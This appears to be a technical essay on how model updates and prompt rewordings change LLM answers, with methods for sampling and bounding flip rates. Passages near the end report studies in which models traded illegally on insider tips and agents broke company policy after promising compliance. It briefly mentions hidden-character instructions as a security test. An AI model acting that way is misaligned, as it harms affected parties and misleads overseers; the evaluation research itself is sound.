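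The 70% doesn't show that the March snapshot could test for primes. About two thirds of the composite numbers in that range are even or end in 5, so checking the last digit would identify them as composite. The June snapshot differed mostly in its default answer, but for a user with a list of primes, nearly every answer went from right to wrong.

The update also changed the effect of a given instruction. Chen and colleagues asked the prime questions with and without a request to think step by step:

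| Snapshot | Without the request | With the request | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% | +24.4 |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% | +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% | −0.9 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% | +15.8 |

In March, asking for visible reasoning helped GPT-4 but not GPT-3.5, and three months later the reverse was true. This request does more than reword the prompt, but the result shows that the measured effect of a prompt change can disappear when the model is updated.

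Scoring can't explain all the changes. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June snapshots, while two runs of the same snapshot differed on only 2.8% of answers (March) or 7.0% (June). On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy was about 54% on both snapshots, but 28% of its answers changed.

### What recent upgrades did

Keeping an old prompt is still risky with later models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested two fixed prompts on successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. The models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted a grade as correct if it matched a human assessor's. With the UMBRELA prompt, the model gives a grade directly. With the EXAM prompt, it rates how well the passage answers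 a list of questions, and those ratings determine the grade.

| Prompt and test set | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA, 2019 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| EXAM, 2019 | 39.0% | 45.1% |
| UMBRELA, 2020 | 60.3% | 38.7% |
| EXAM, 2020 | 50.4% | 51.4% |

On both test sets, UMBRELA was the better prompt for the old version and EXAM was better for the new one. A developer who compared the prompts on GPT-4o mini and kept the better one would have had the worse prompt after the upgrade.

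Yu and colleagues also counted regressions, cases that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. They report a rate of 28.0% for UMBRELA in this upgrade and describe it as a share of the old version's correct grades. That can't be right, because accuracy fell by more than 20 points from at most 60%, so the new version must have lost at least a third of the correct grades. The figure makes sense as a share of all grades, which would mean the new version lost nearly half of the correct ones.

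A new model version can be more accurate overall and still get some answers wrong that the old version got right. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1 with UMBRELA on both test sets, yet it got wrong 5.7% of the grades that its predecessor had got right. The lowest rate the researchers highlight is 2.3%, for the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Some of these new errors may be ordinary variation between runs. The researchers repeated the Gemini runs three times and found that accuracy barely changed, but they don't report how many individual grades changed.

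To find out why grades got worse, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the written reasoning of old and new Gemini versions. Formatting errors accounted for under 5% of the regressions with UMBRELA and none with EXAM. The most common causes were giving too much weight to one aspect of the passage (31% with UMBRELA) and being too strict with marginally relevant passages (33% with EXAM). In 18% of the EXAM cases, the new version reasoned correctly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. These percentages rely on one model's classifications, and the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand.

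### Pinned versions and retirement dates

A developer can avoid unexpected updates by pinning a snapshot, which means requesting a dated version of the model by name instead of the provider's current one. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt (2026)* recommends pinning where possible and rerunning the tests after every update, even a minor one. It also suggests monitoring the product's performance and keeping a few test cases that reveal characteristic changes in behaviour.

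Pinning a model version only postpones the move to another model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened to Tursio, a company whose software turns questions in ordinary language into database searches. The software was built on GPT-4-32k, and in June 2024 OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut that model down. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, but OpenAI scheduled that model for shutdown in July 2025 with only three months' notice, so Tursio moved again, to GPT-4.1.

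With the old prompts, the company's test pass rate fell from 100% on GPT-4-32k to 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. The failures included invented column names, missing sort instructions and, on GPT-4.5-preview, replies in the wrong format. These losses are small, but a single search takes 33 model calls on average, so an error in one call per thousand would affect about 3% of searches.

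The comparison is somewhat biased against the new models because the developers had refined the old prompts until every test passed on GPT-4-32k. Any other model, even an equally good one, would probably have failed a few.

OpenAI warns in its GPT-4.1 guide, which Tripathi and colleagues quote, that prompts written for other models may not work immediately. GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions more closely and is less likely to infer unstated rules. Tursio's old prompt for extracting search filters had a few short instructions and some examples. The new one gives explicit instructions for using brackets and commas, inferring implied columns, and what to return if there are no filters. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

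That result shows that the known failures could be fixed, but it gives little evidence of how the prompts handle searches outside the test suite. The company therefore also built a set of 110 questions from customers' past searches, including reworded questions and ones with unstated conditions. Its procedure is to run this set on each new model version, rewrite the prompts that fail, repeat until everything passes, and then run the original tests.

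### Comparing two versions item by item

An upgrade test needs access to both versions, so it has to start before the old one shuts down. The tester runs the same items on both versions several times, with the same wordings and settings, and must score the answers the same way. If a language model does the scoring, its version must also stay fixed, because the results of Yu and colleagues show that an updated judge can score the same text differently.

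Suppose the comparison covers 1,000 items under one wording:

| | Right on the new version | Wrong on the new version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the old version | 820 | 40 | 860 |
| Wrong on the old version | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

After the update, the prompt's accuracy rises from 86% to 89%, but the model now gets 40 items wrong that it used to get right. If rerunning the same version typically turns 15 right answers wrong, the update accounts for about 25 of the 40. Running those 40 items several more times would show which failures are consistent.

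The tester should build this table for every wording, since an update can change how a wording affects the answer. An item that passed under every paraphrase on the old version may fail under one of them on the new version, and testing only the standard wording would miss this.

In a related experiment, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, 2026) gave three open models the same role description, memories and rules, and tested whether each followed company policy, often under pressure to break it. As a baseline, they compared two sets of runs of the same model, and found that compliance differed by at most 0.8 points. It differed by 3.3 points between GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemma 4, and by 2.5 between Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The difference between GLM and DeepSeek was 0.7 points, and the researchers conclude that swapping those two preserved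 the agent's behaviour.

That conclusion goes too far, because similar overall rates can hide changes in individual cases. The experiment does show that a new model's assurances can't replace testing. When asked beforehand, every model promised strong compliance in every run, but GLM broke the rules in 6.2% of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%.

After the comparison, the tester should read the replies behind the consistent regressions, because the right fix depends on the kind of failure. If the answer is right but the software can't read it, as with GPT-4's extra formatting marks, changing the parser may be enough. If the model stops before finishing, as GPT-4 did with JSON, the prompt needs a different format or a clearer request for the final output. If the model interprets the task differently, the instructions need to be revised.

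### Can the tester tell which items will regress?

The comparison would take less work if the tester could predict regressions and check only the items at risk. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether low confidence predicted a wrong answer from the new version among the items that the old version got right. They used five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus one much larger jump in ability.

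The old version's confidence, which is available before anyone runs the new version, was a fairly good predictor on multiple-choice questions. Its AUROC on MMLU-Pro was between 0.74 and 0.84 across the five ordinary updates. On the coding problems in HumanEval, it was between 0.44 and 0.64, close to chance. A single mistake anywhere in a program can make it fail, and confidence averaged over all the tokens may not reflect that mistake.

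Signals from the new version did better on some tasks, but no signal was best on every task. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 for items that the old version had got right, but in use nobody knows which items those are. Across all items, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, presumably because the old version had also got many of the low-confidence items wrong.

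Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of items back to the old version. Only one of the three cases they discuss had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or three problems. In the other two, the old version's mistakes largely cancelled out the repairs. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results. A developer using a commercial model could rely on this method only until the provider retires the old version.

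### Adapting the prompt

The regressions can also serve as training material for a new prompt. In *Learning from Contrastive Prompts*, Li, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) run both models on a small training set and select the items the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong. A language model explains why the new model failed on three of these, summarises the reasons and writes a new prompt. After ten such attempts, they score the candidates on the training set, show the language model the three best and the three worst, and ask it for a prompt that follows the pattern of the good ones. They repeat this for up to 50 rounds.

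They tested the method on 17 difficult reasoning tasks, each with 50 training items and 200 test items. In one experiment, they moved from Claude 3 Haiku to the stronger Claude 3 Sonnet and compared adapting the Haiku prompt, optimizing a prompt from scratch on Sonnet, and keeping the Haiku prompt unchanged. They measured how often each approach won on a task. With the prompts from the final round, adaptation won 50% of its comparisons and optimizing from scratch won 56%. With the prompts that had scored best in training, adaptation won 68%. However, on the three tasks that required world knowledge, the unchanged Haiku prompt did best whichever way the prompts were selected.

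Training on regressions is therefore a reasonable approach, but it has no clear advantage over starting again. If a tenth of 50 training items are regressions, the method has only five examples to learn from. A prompt that fixes those five may break items that both models used to get right, so the whole item-by-item comparison has to be run again, preferably with some items not used in the adaptation. Haiku and Sonnet are two sizes of the same generation, so this experiment only approximates a version upgrade.

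*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids a separate prompt search for each task. It optimizes prompts for both the old and new models on a few practice tasks, and a language model summarizes how the two sets differ. Another model uses this summary to rewrite the prompts for new tasks. On HumanEval, the best prompt for GPT-4o scored 92.3% when reused on OpenAI's o3, while o3's own best prompt scored 98.4%. With o3 as the new model, PromptBridge improved results on SWE-Bench, a set of real software repairs, by 27% compared with reusing the old prompt.

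In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues at Amazon (2026) change less of the prompt. They keep the definitions and decision rules fixed and search only for better ways to specify the output and fit the new model's conventions. Their task was to extract product details, such as colour or screen size, from shop listings. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of extracted details that are correct with the share of correct details that the model finds.

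| New model | Standard prompt | Automatically adapted | Adapted by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 75.1% | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| Nova Pro | 74.8% | 76.3% | not reported |
| Nova Premier | 77.5% | 77.9% | not reported |

These results are for text-only prompts. The gains are small but larger than the sampling error, and on Nova Lite the automatic method nearly matched the experts with far less manual work. Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that the task instructions transfer reliably but the output format needs adapting. But their search never changes the instructions, so they can't tell whether rewriting them would have helped more. Formatting caused few of the regressions in Yu and colleagues' relevance judges, so adapting only the output format would probably have fixed little there.

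## Validating a system when flips cannot be predicted

Testing a system with one prompt wording supports a claim about other wordings only if they have nearly the same effect, or if the tester can work out how their effects differ. Engineers can test a bridge with the heaviest lorry it will have to carry, and because strain grows with weight, that test covers every lighter lorry. Prompt wordings have no such order, and nobody knows how to identify the hardest one in advance, so passing a test with one wording is weak evidence that the system will pass with another.

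When flips cannot be predicted, the tester has to rely on sampling. The tester draws rewordings at random from those the system might receive, runs them, and calculates the highest plausible flip rate among the untested ones. This is weaker than a prediction because it does not identify which rewordings will cause a flip.

### Which wordings to sample

A random sample supports claims only about the population it came from. If a developer's software inserts every request into the same template, only the users' text needs sampling, because the template never varies. If users write the whole prompt, all of it needs sampling. Cao and colleagues point out that most earlier research varied only the general instructions for a task, although real requests often don't separate the instructions from the case at hand.

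Software can generate the rewordings. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that offers 68 kinds of change in 11 families, and testers can choose which families to use. Some families don't belong in a test of ordinary reliability. One hides instructions in characters that people can't see, which tests security against attackers. Another introduces negations, which keep the correct answer the same but change what the question asks.

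The result depends on which family of prompt changes is tested. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random vocabulary changes lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 6.9% of its original value, and mildly toxic wording lowered it by 2.8%. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that replacing words with synonyms lowered scores for nearly all models and tasks, while syntax changes had mixed effects and sometimes raised scores.

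A catalogue of changes also doesn't show how often users make each one. Suppose typing errors flip 20% of answers and clean paraphrases flip 2%. A test with equal numbers of both would give a flip rate of 11%. If only a tenth of real requests contain typing errors and the rest are clean paraphrases, the rate in use is 3.8%. Logs of past requests can supply these proportions.

Checking generated paraphrases by hand matters more for counting flips than for ranking models. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write more than 200 paraphrases of the instructions for each of 25 tasks and checked them all by hand. They found that 90% were correct on a set of simple language tasks and 84% on a harder set. Removing the faulty ones hardly changed the ranking of the models, so they suggest that testers can skip the manual check. Skipping it would make a flip count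 unreliable, however, because a sample of 60 unchecked paraphrases would include six to ten faulty ones, while a true flip rate of 5% would produce only about three flips.

### How many to draw

Suppose a share $f$ of all rewordings would flip the answer. The probability that $n$ independent draws include no flip is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest flip rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

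$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Draws, all without a flip | Flip rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 60 randomly drawn rewordings produce no flips, that rules out a flip rate above about 5%, but a sample this small will usually miss rare flips. If one rewording in a thousand flips the answer, 60 draws have a 6% chance of including one, and raising that chance to 95% requires about 3,000 draws. A product that handles 10,000 requests a day would receive about ten such rewordings in that time.

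A single flip among the 60 raises the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%. With a noisy model, every draw needs several runs.

The calculation assumes that the draws are independent. Suppose the tester rewords six items ten times each, and for each item either every rewording flips the answer or none does. The 60 draws then provide only as much information as six, and a test with no flips limits the flip rate only to 39%. To estimate a rate across many items, it is better to reword 60 different items once each. An especially important item, such as a question about a drug overdose, needs 60 rewordings of its own.

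A low overall flip rate can also hide a high rate in one group of users. Even if the overall rate is below 5%, every answer could flip for a group that sends 4% of the requests. To show that the rate is below 5% in each of ten groups, the tester needs 600 draws.

### Average, low percentile or worst case

With many wordings tested, someone has to decide which number to report. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend choosing it by use. A developer who will fix one template cares about the best accuracy that any template reaches, and should confirm it on new items, because the best of 200 scores is partly luck. A company presenting a new model should report the average. For products in which users see and edit the prompt, they propose a combined score:

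$$\text{best} \times \big(1 - (\text{best} - \text{average})\big)$$

On a rhyming task, an instruction-trained version of Falcon-7B reached 74% with its best template but averaged 17% across templates. The gap is 0.57, so its combined score is $0.74 \times (1 - 0.57)$, or about 0.32.

None of these numbers measures how badly the system performs for a user with an unlucky wording. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggests reporting percentiles of accuracy across templates. The median describes typical performance. The 95th percentile is the accuracy an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile is what a user without that skill might get.

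Testers can use a random sample of templates to put a bound on a low percentile of accuracy. The chance that 59 randomly drawn templates all miss the worst 5% is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the lowest accuracy among the 59 is no higher than the 5th percentile, whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the measurements are accurate.

No sample supports a similar claim about the worst case. After $n$ wordings, the next one drawn has a 1 in $n+1$ chance of being worse than all of them, and nothing limits how much worse. Cao and colleagues calculated how the scores of Llama-2-70B would have changed if they had tested fewer wordings of each request:

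| Wordings per request | Worst score | Best score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.0% | 37.3% | 16.3 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 42.0% | 24.5 |
| 5 | 14.0% | 47.6% | 33.6 |
| 8 | 11.2% | 52.2% | 41.0 |
| 11 | 9.4% | 54.9% | 45.5 |

They conclude that ten paraphrases are enough because the scores level off, but the eleventh wording still widened the gap by 1.3 points. The gaps match, to within 1%, those expected for random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 14.4 points, which keep growing as draws are added. With 20 wordings, the expected gap would be about 54 points. Growth must slow eventually because no score can fall below zero, but eleven wordings are too few to show where it ends.

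Part of this growth is probably due to chance, because repeated runs of a single wording would also widen the gap. The worst score therefore depends partly on how many wordings and runs a study used, and two studies' worst scores are comparable only if those numbers are equal.

The same happens with formats. Sclar and colleagues estimate that testing 20 formats instead of 10 would increase the spread by at least five points in about 17% of tasks.

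### Searching for the best and worst format

Testing every format on every item is expensive, and most of the effort goes into formats that are neither the best nor the worst. FormatSpread concentrates on the extremes by treating each format as a slot machine with unknown odds. A gambler who wants the best machine should try them all a little and then play mainly the promising ones. The method is called Thompson sampling:

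1. Draw a set of formats from the grammar, such as 320. For each, keep a probability distribution over its possible accuracy. After $S$ correct answers to $N$ items, this is a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha + S$ and $\beta + N - S$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ express the initial guess.
2. Draw one random value from each format's distribution, and choose the format with the highest value.
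3. Run that format on 20 items it hasn't had yet, and update its distribution.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone.
5. Spend the other half in the same way on finding the worst format, choosing the lowest value each time and starting from the results already collected.

The random draws balance trying new formats against confirming good ones. Suppose the model has answered 14 of 20 items correctly with one format and 120 of 200 with another. With a neutral initial guess, draws for the first format mostly fall between 48% and 85%, and draws for the second between 53% and 67%. The less tested format therefore often gets the higher draw and is tested on another batch. If it then does badly, its distribution shifts down and the search turns to other formats.

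Testing 320 formats on 1,000 items each takes 320,000 evaluations. With 51,200 evaluations, Thompson sampling estimated the accuracy gap between the best and worst formats to within one point, on average over 31 tasks. Using the same number of evaluations to test every format on 160 items gave an average error of four points. The error was 11 points for a method that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each format's measured accuracy. A slightly smaller search on GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task.

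If the search has found the worst of 320 randomly drawn formats, a new format from the same grammar has only a 1 in 321 chance of being worse. That is a strong result for a developer whose users choose their own formatting, but it concerns a format's accuracy over all items, not individual answers. Sclar and colleagues also note that a product developer can reasonably settle on one format that works well enough, which avoids this source of variation.

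### Estimating all the templates from a few runs

Percentiles require an estimate for every template. PromptEval, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, gets these estimates from a small share of the runs by borrowing a model from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who answered different questions. Each template $i$ has a quality $\theta_i$ and each item $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$, and in the simplest version the probability of a correct answer is

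$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The tester repeatedly picks the template with the fewest runs so far and pairs it with one of the least-used items. Fitting the template qualities and item difficulties to the results takes seconds on a laptop. The fitted model then predicts results for the untested combinations, and averaging each template's observed and predicted results gives its estimated accuracy. Sorting these estimates gives the percentiles.

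With 200 runs, the method estimated the median accurately, in most cases using less than a hundredth of the computation of a full test. On MMLU, it estimated percentiles across 100 templates with about as much computation as testing two templates in full. The extremes were harder to estimate and needed more runs, including the 5th percentile, which matters most for safety. The estimates improved when the method could also use a numerical summary of each template's text, so wording does help to predict average accuracy once some results from the same language model are available.

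PromptEval can't identify flips because its formula doesn't allow for a particular template suiting a particular item. With template qualities of 1 and 0.5 and item difficulties of 0 and 2, the better template has a 73% chance of a correct answer on the easy item and 27% on the hard one, while the other has 62% and 18%. Under this formula, the better template is better on every item, whatever the values. Sadrieh's results on the pairing of template and item contradict this. Such pairing effects largely cancel out when averaged over many items, so PromptEval can estimate a template's accuracy well and still be wrong about single answers.

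Running nearly every version of a prompt instead is expensive. DOVE, a dataset by Habba and colleagues, combines six ways of labelling the options, seven separators, six option orders, 13 phrasings, and prompts with or without solved examples, which makes 6,552 versions of each item. Running them for 7,800 items on five small open models produced about 250 million answers and took about 5,000 hours on graphics processors, which would cost more than $25,000 on a commercial cloud service. The dataset still covers only multiple-choice questions and five kinds of change.

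On HellaSwag, the accuracy of one model, OLMo, ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the version. That range overstates the effect of harmless changes, because one option order puts the correct answer first in every item. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% with that order and close to zero with an order that never put the correct answer first.

DOVE also contains items that a model gets right under every version and others that it always gets wrong. A tester could therefore try a few versions of every item, then use the remaining tests on the items whose results vary. The estimate of the overall flip rate must then give each item its original weight, or the items that vary will count too much.

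### When the guarantee lapses

A limit on the flip rate holds only for the users, items and model used in the sample. A hospital might test a triage system on doctors' wordings and later open it to patients, who describe symptoms differently. The old result then does not apply to the patients' requests. It also does not cover new items, such as questions about a new disease. A new model version invalidates the result even if the users and items stay the same, and the tester has to compare the versions item by item.

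Editing the prompt also ends the guarantee. If a tester finds a flip, changes the instructions and gets no flips on the same 60 rewordings, the second result is not a fair test, because the edit was aimed at those rewordings. The edited prompt needs a fresh sample. Even with fresh samples, repeated attempts make it more likely that a prompt will pass by luck. A prompt with a true flip rate of 5% has a 4.6% chance of producing no flips in 60 draws, but if ten such prompts are tested, the chance that at least one produces no flips is 38%.

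Sampling has to continue after release because the original result can't show whether users or items have changed since. A developer can count flips without knowing the correct answers, so they can take 60 live requests each week, reword them, and compare the answers. If the flip rate has risen to 5%, each week's sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one flip. It would usually miss a rise to 0.5%.

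### What one wording can hide

Organisations often choose a model from a leaderboard, a public ranking by test score that normally uses one template. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) made small changes to MMLU and re-ranked 11 open models. Some moved up to eight places. When the researchers shuffled the answer options in three subjects, Yi-6B fell from third to ninth, while the top two kept their places.

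The reported agreement between the rankings before and after shuffling is 0.564, on a scale where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means identical. But the published ranks give about 0.83, since only 9 of the 55 pairs of models changed order. Several models were within a few points of each other, so small differences could reorder them. Many of the tests counted the option whose letter had the highest probability as the model's answer, and this scoring method can itself create instability. Some other changes to the test hardly affected the ranking.

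Mizrahi and colleagues found larger reversals among instruction paraphrases. On one reasoning task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 under one paraphrase and ninth under another, though they chose this pair of paraphrases because its rankings disagreed the most. Vera Zúñiga cites a 2026 result by Kostiuk and Enevoldsen in which any of six embedding models could rank first, given a suitable choice of prompts. Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers for tasks such as search.

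Large differences between models hold up better when prompts are reworded. Maia Polo and colleagues tested 15 open models on all of MMLU with 100 templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template. On individual subjects, most models' accuracy varied by about ten points across templates. When GPT-4o-mini judged four models of similar ability, 36% of the judging prompts changed the models' order. A buyer can trust a wide lead on a broad test, but a two-point lead under one template is little reason to prefer a model.

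Models often score higher with a benchmark's original wording than they do on average across other wordings. In tests of four older OpenAI models by Mizrahi and colleagues, the original instructions scored above the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. In DOVE, Mistral-7B's accuracy with the original prompt was more than one standard deviation above its average in 35 of 57 MMLU subjects. A developer who tests only the benchmark's wording will therefore tend to overestimate how well the model handles other wordings.

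Rewording can also change the result of a safety test. In a scenario by Scheurer and colleagues, a model acts as a trading agent for a company in trouble, receives a tip about a coming merger, and must decide whether to trade on it illegally. A later experiment tested seven models on 36 rewordings of this scenario, running each one 300 times at temperature 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B refused every time. The other four models, from Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba, traded illegally at rates that depended heavily on the wording. For three of them, the rate went from 0% under one wording to between 70% and 88% under another.

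Some of the rewordings changed small details that could arguably affect the decision, such as the size of the stock's loss. The company's name should not matter, but Llama-3.3-70B traded illegally in 43% of runs when its employer was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. With 300 runs each, chance explains only a few percentage points of that difference. Repeating the original scenario in six batches of 300 runs also produced far less variation than rewording it.

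A safety tester who happened to choose a wording with no violations in 300 runs could have said, with 95% confidence, that the model breaks the law less than 1% of the time. That would have been correct for that wording, but another wording had a violation rate more than 70 percentage points higher. Three hundred runs of one wording are still a sample of only one wording. For the models that always refused, 36 wordings without violations would still be consistent with up to 8% of similar wordings producing them, even if the 36 had been a random sample. The four models that did break the law did so more often in the original scenario than in the average rewording, so the published wording made them look worse than they typically were.

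### Changing the system instead

If testing every wording is impossible, a developer can try to make the wording matter less. Voronov and colleagues propose template ensembles. The system puts each item into several templates, averages the probabilities that the model gives to each label, and chooses the label with the highest average. These are the accuracies on film reviews, with standard deviations over five random repetitions:

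| Model | One template | Five templates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 79% ± 17 | 85% ± 9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83% ± 14 | 95% ± 1 |
| Falcon 1B | 65% ± 17 | 74% ± 7 |
| Falcon 7B | 77% ± 16 | 81% ± 0 |
| Falcon 40B | 79% ± 17 | 93% ± 1 |

This is a large improvement for a method that needs no training and no search for a good template, but it takes five times as much computation. Smaller ensembles were sometimes unstable because one bad template could lower the result. Using more than five templates added little. Majority voting, instead of averaging probabilities, worked poorly on tasks with many labels, which is a problem for developers whose provider doesn't reveal probabilities.

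Cao and colleagues tried three remedies on individual requests. With self-refinement, the model rewrites the request in the way it prefers before answering. With voting, it processes all eleven wordings in parallel and averages their probabilities for each next token. With distillation, additional training pushes its responses to different paraphrases closer together. The results for Llama-2-70B were:

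| Method | Worst wording | Average | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 29.2% | 54.9% |
| Self-refinement | 1.0% | 15.7% | 49.8% |
| Voting | 31.4% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Distillation | 8.0% | 26.4% | 50.2% |

Self-refinement nearly halved the average score, so the wording a model prefers is a poor guide to the wording it answers well. Distillation made the scores slightly more consistent but lowered them. Voting looks best, with a score above the average without voting and far above the worst case. On the 13-billion-parameter model, however, voting scored 17.3%, well below the 24.0% average without it.

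The scores for voting are identical because the experiment gave the system the same eleven wordings whichever one a user might have typed. A real product would have to write the paraphrases from the user's text, so two users who worded the same request differently would get different sets of paraphrases and possibly different answers. A paraphrase that changed the meaning would also get a vote. The 31.4% is therefore not the worst case for a working product, which the experiment did not measure.

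Training on varied prompts avoids the extra computation at each request. Merging the gradients from different phrasings reduced variation in small models, and *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (2026) trains models on pairs of clean and altered prompts. However, a model may learn to ignore the kinds of change it was trained on and stay sensitive to others. *When Punctuation Matters* compares five methods for improving robustness on 52 tasks, including cases where the test data differ from the data used to set up the method. A developer should look for results from such cases before relying on any of these methods.

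A template ensemble has a similar gap. Averaging over five templates cancels much of the templates' effect, but a user's rewording of the item goes into all five. If writing "pleural fluid" instead of "pleural effusion" lowers the margin for "yes" in every template, it also lowers the average, and the answer can still flip. The developer therefore has to sample users' wordings again with the whole ensemble in place. Ruling out a flip rate above one in a thousand still takes about 3,000 draws, and each draw takes five runs of the model, for a total of about 15,000 runs.
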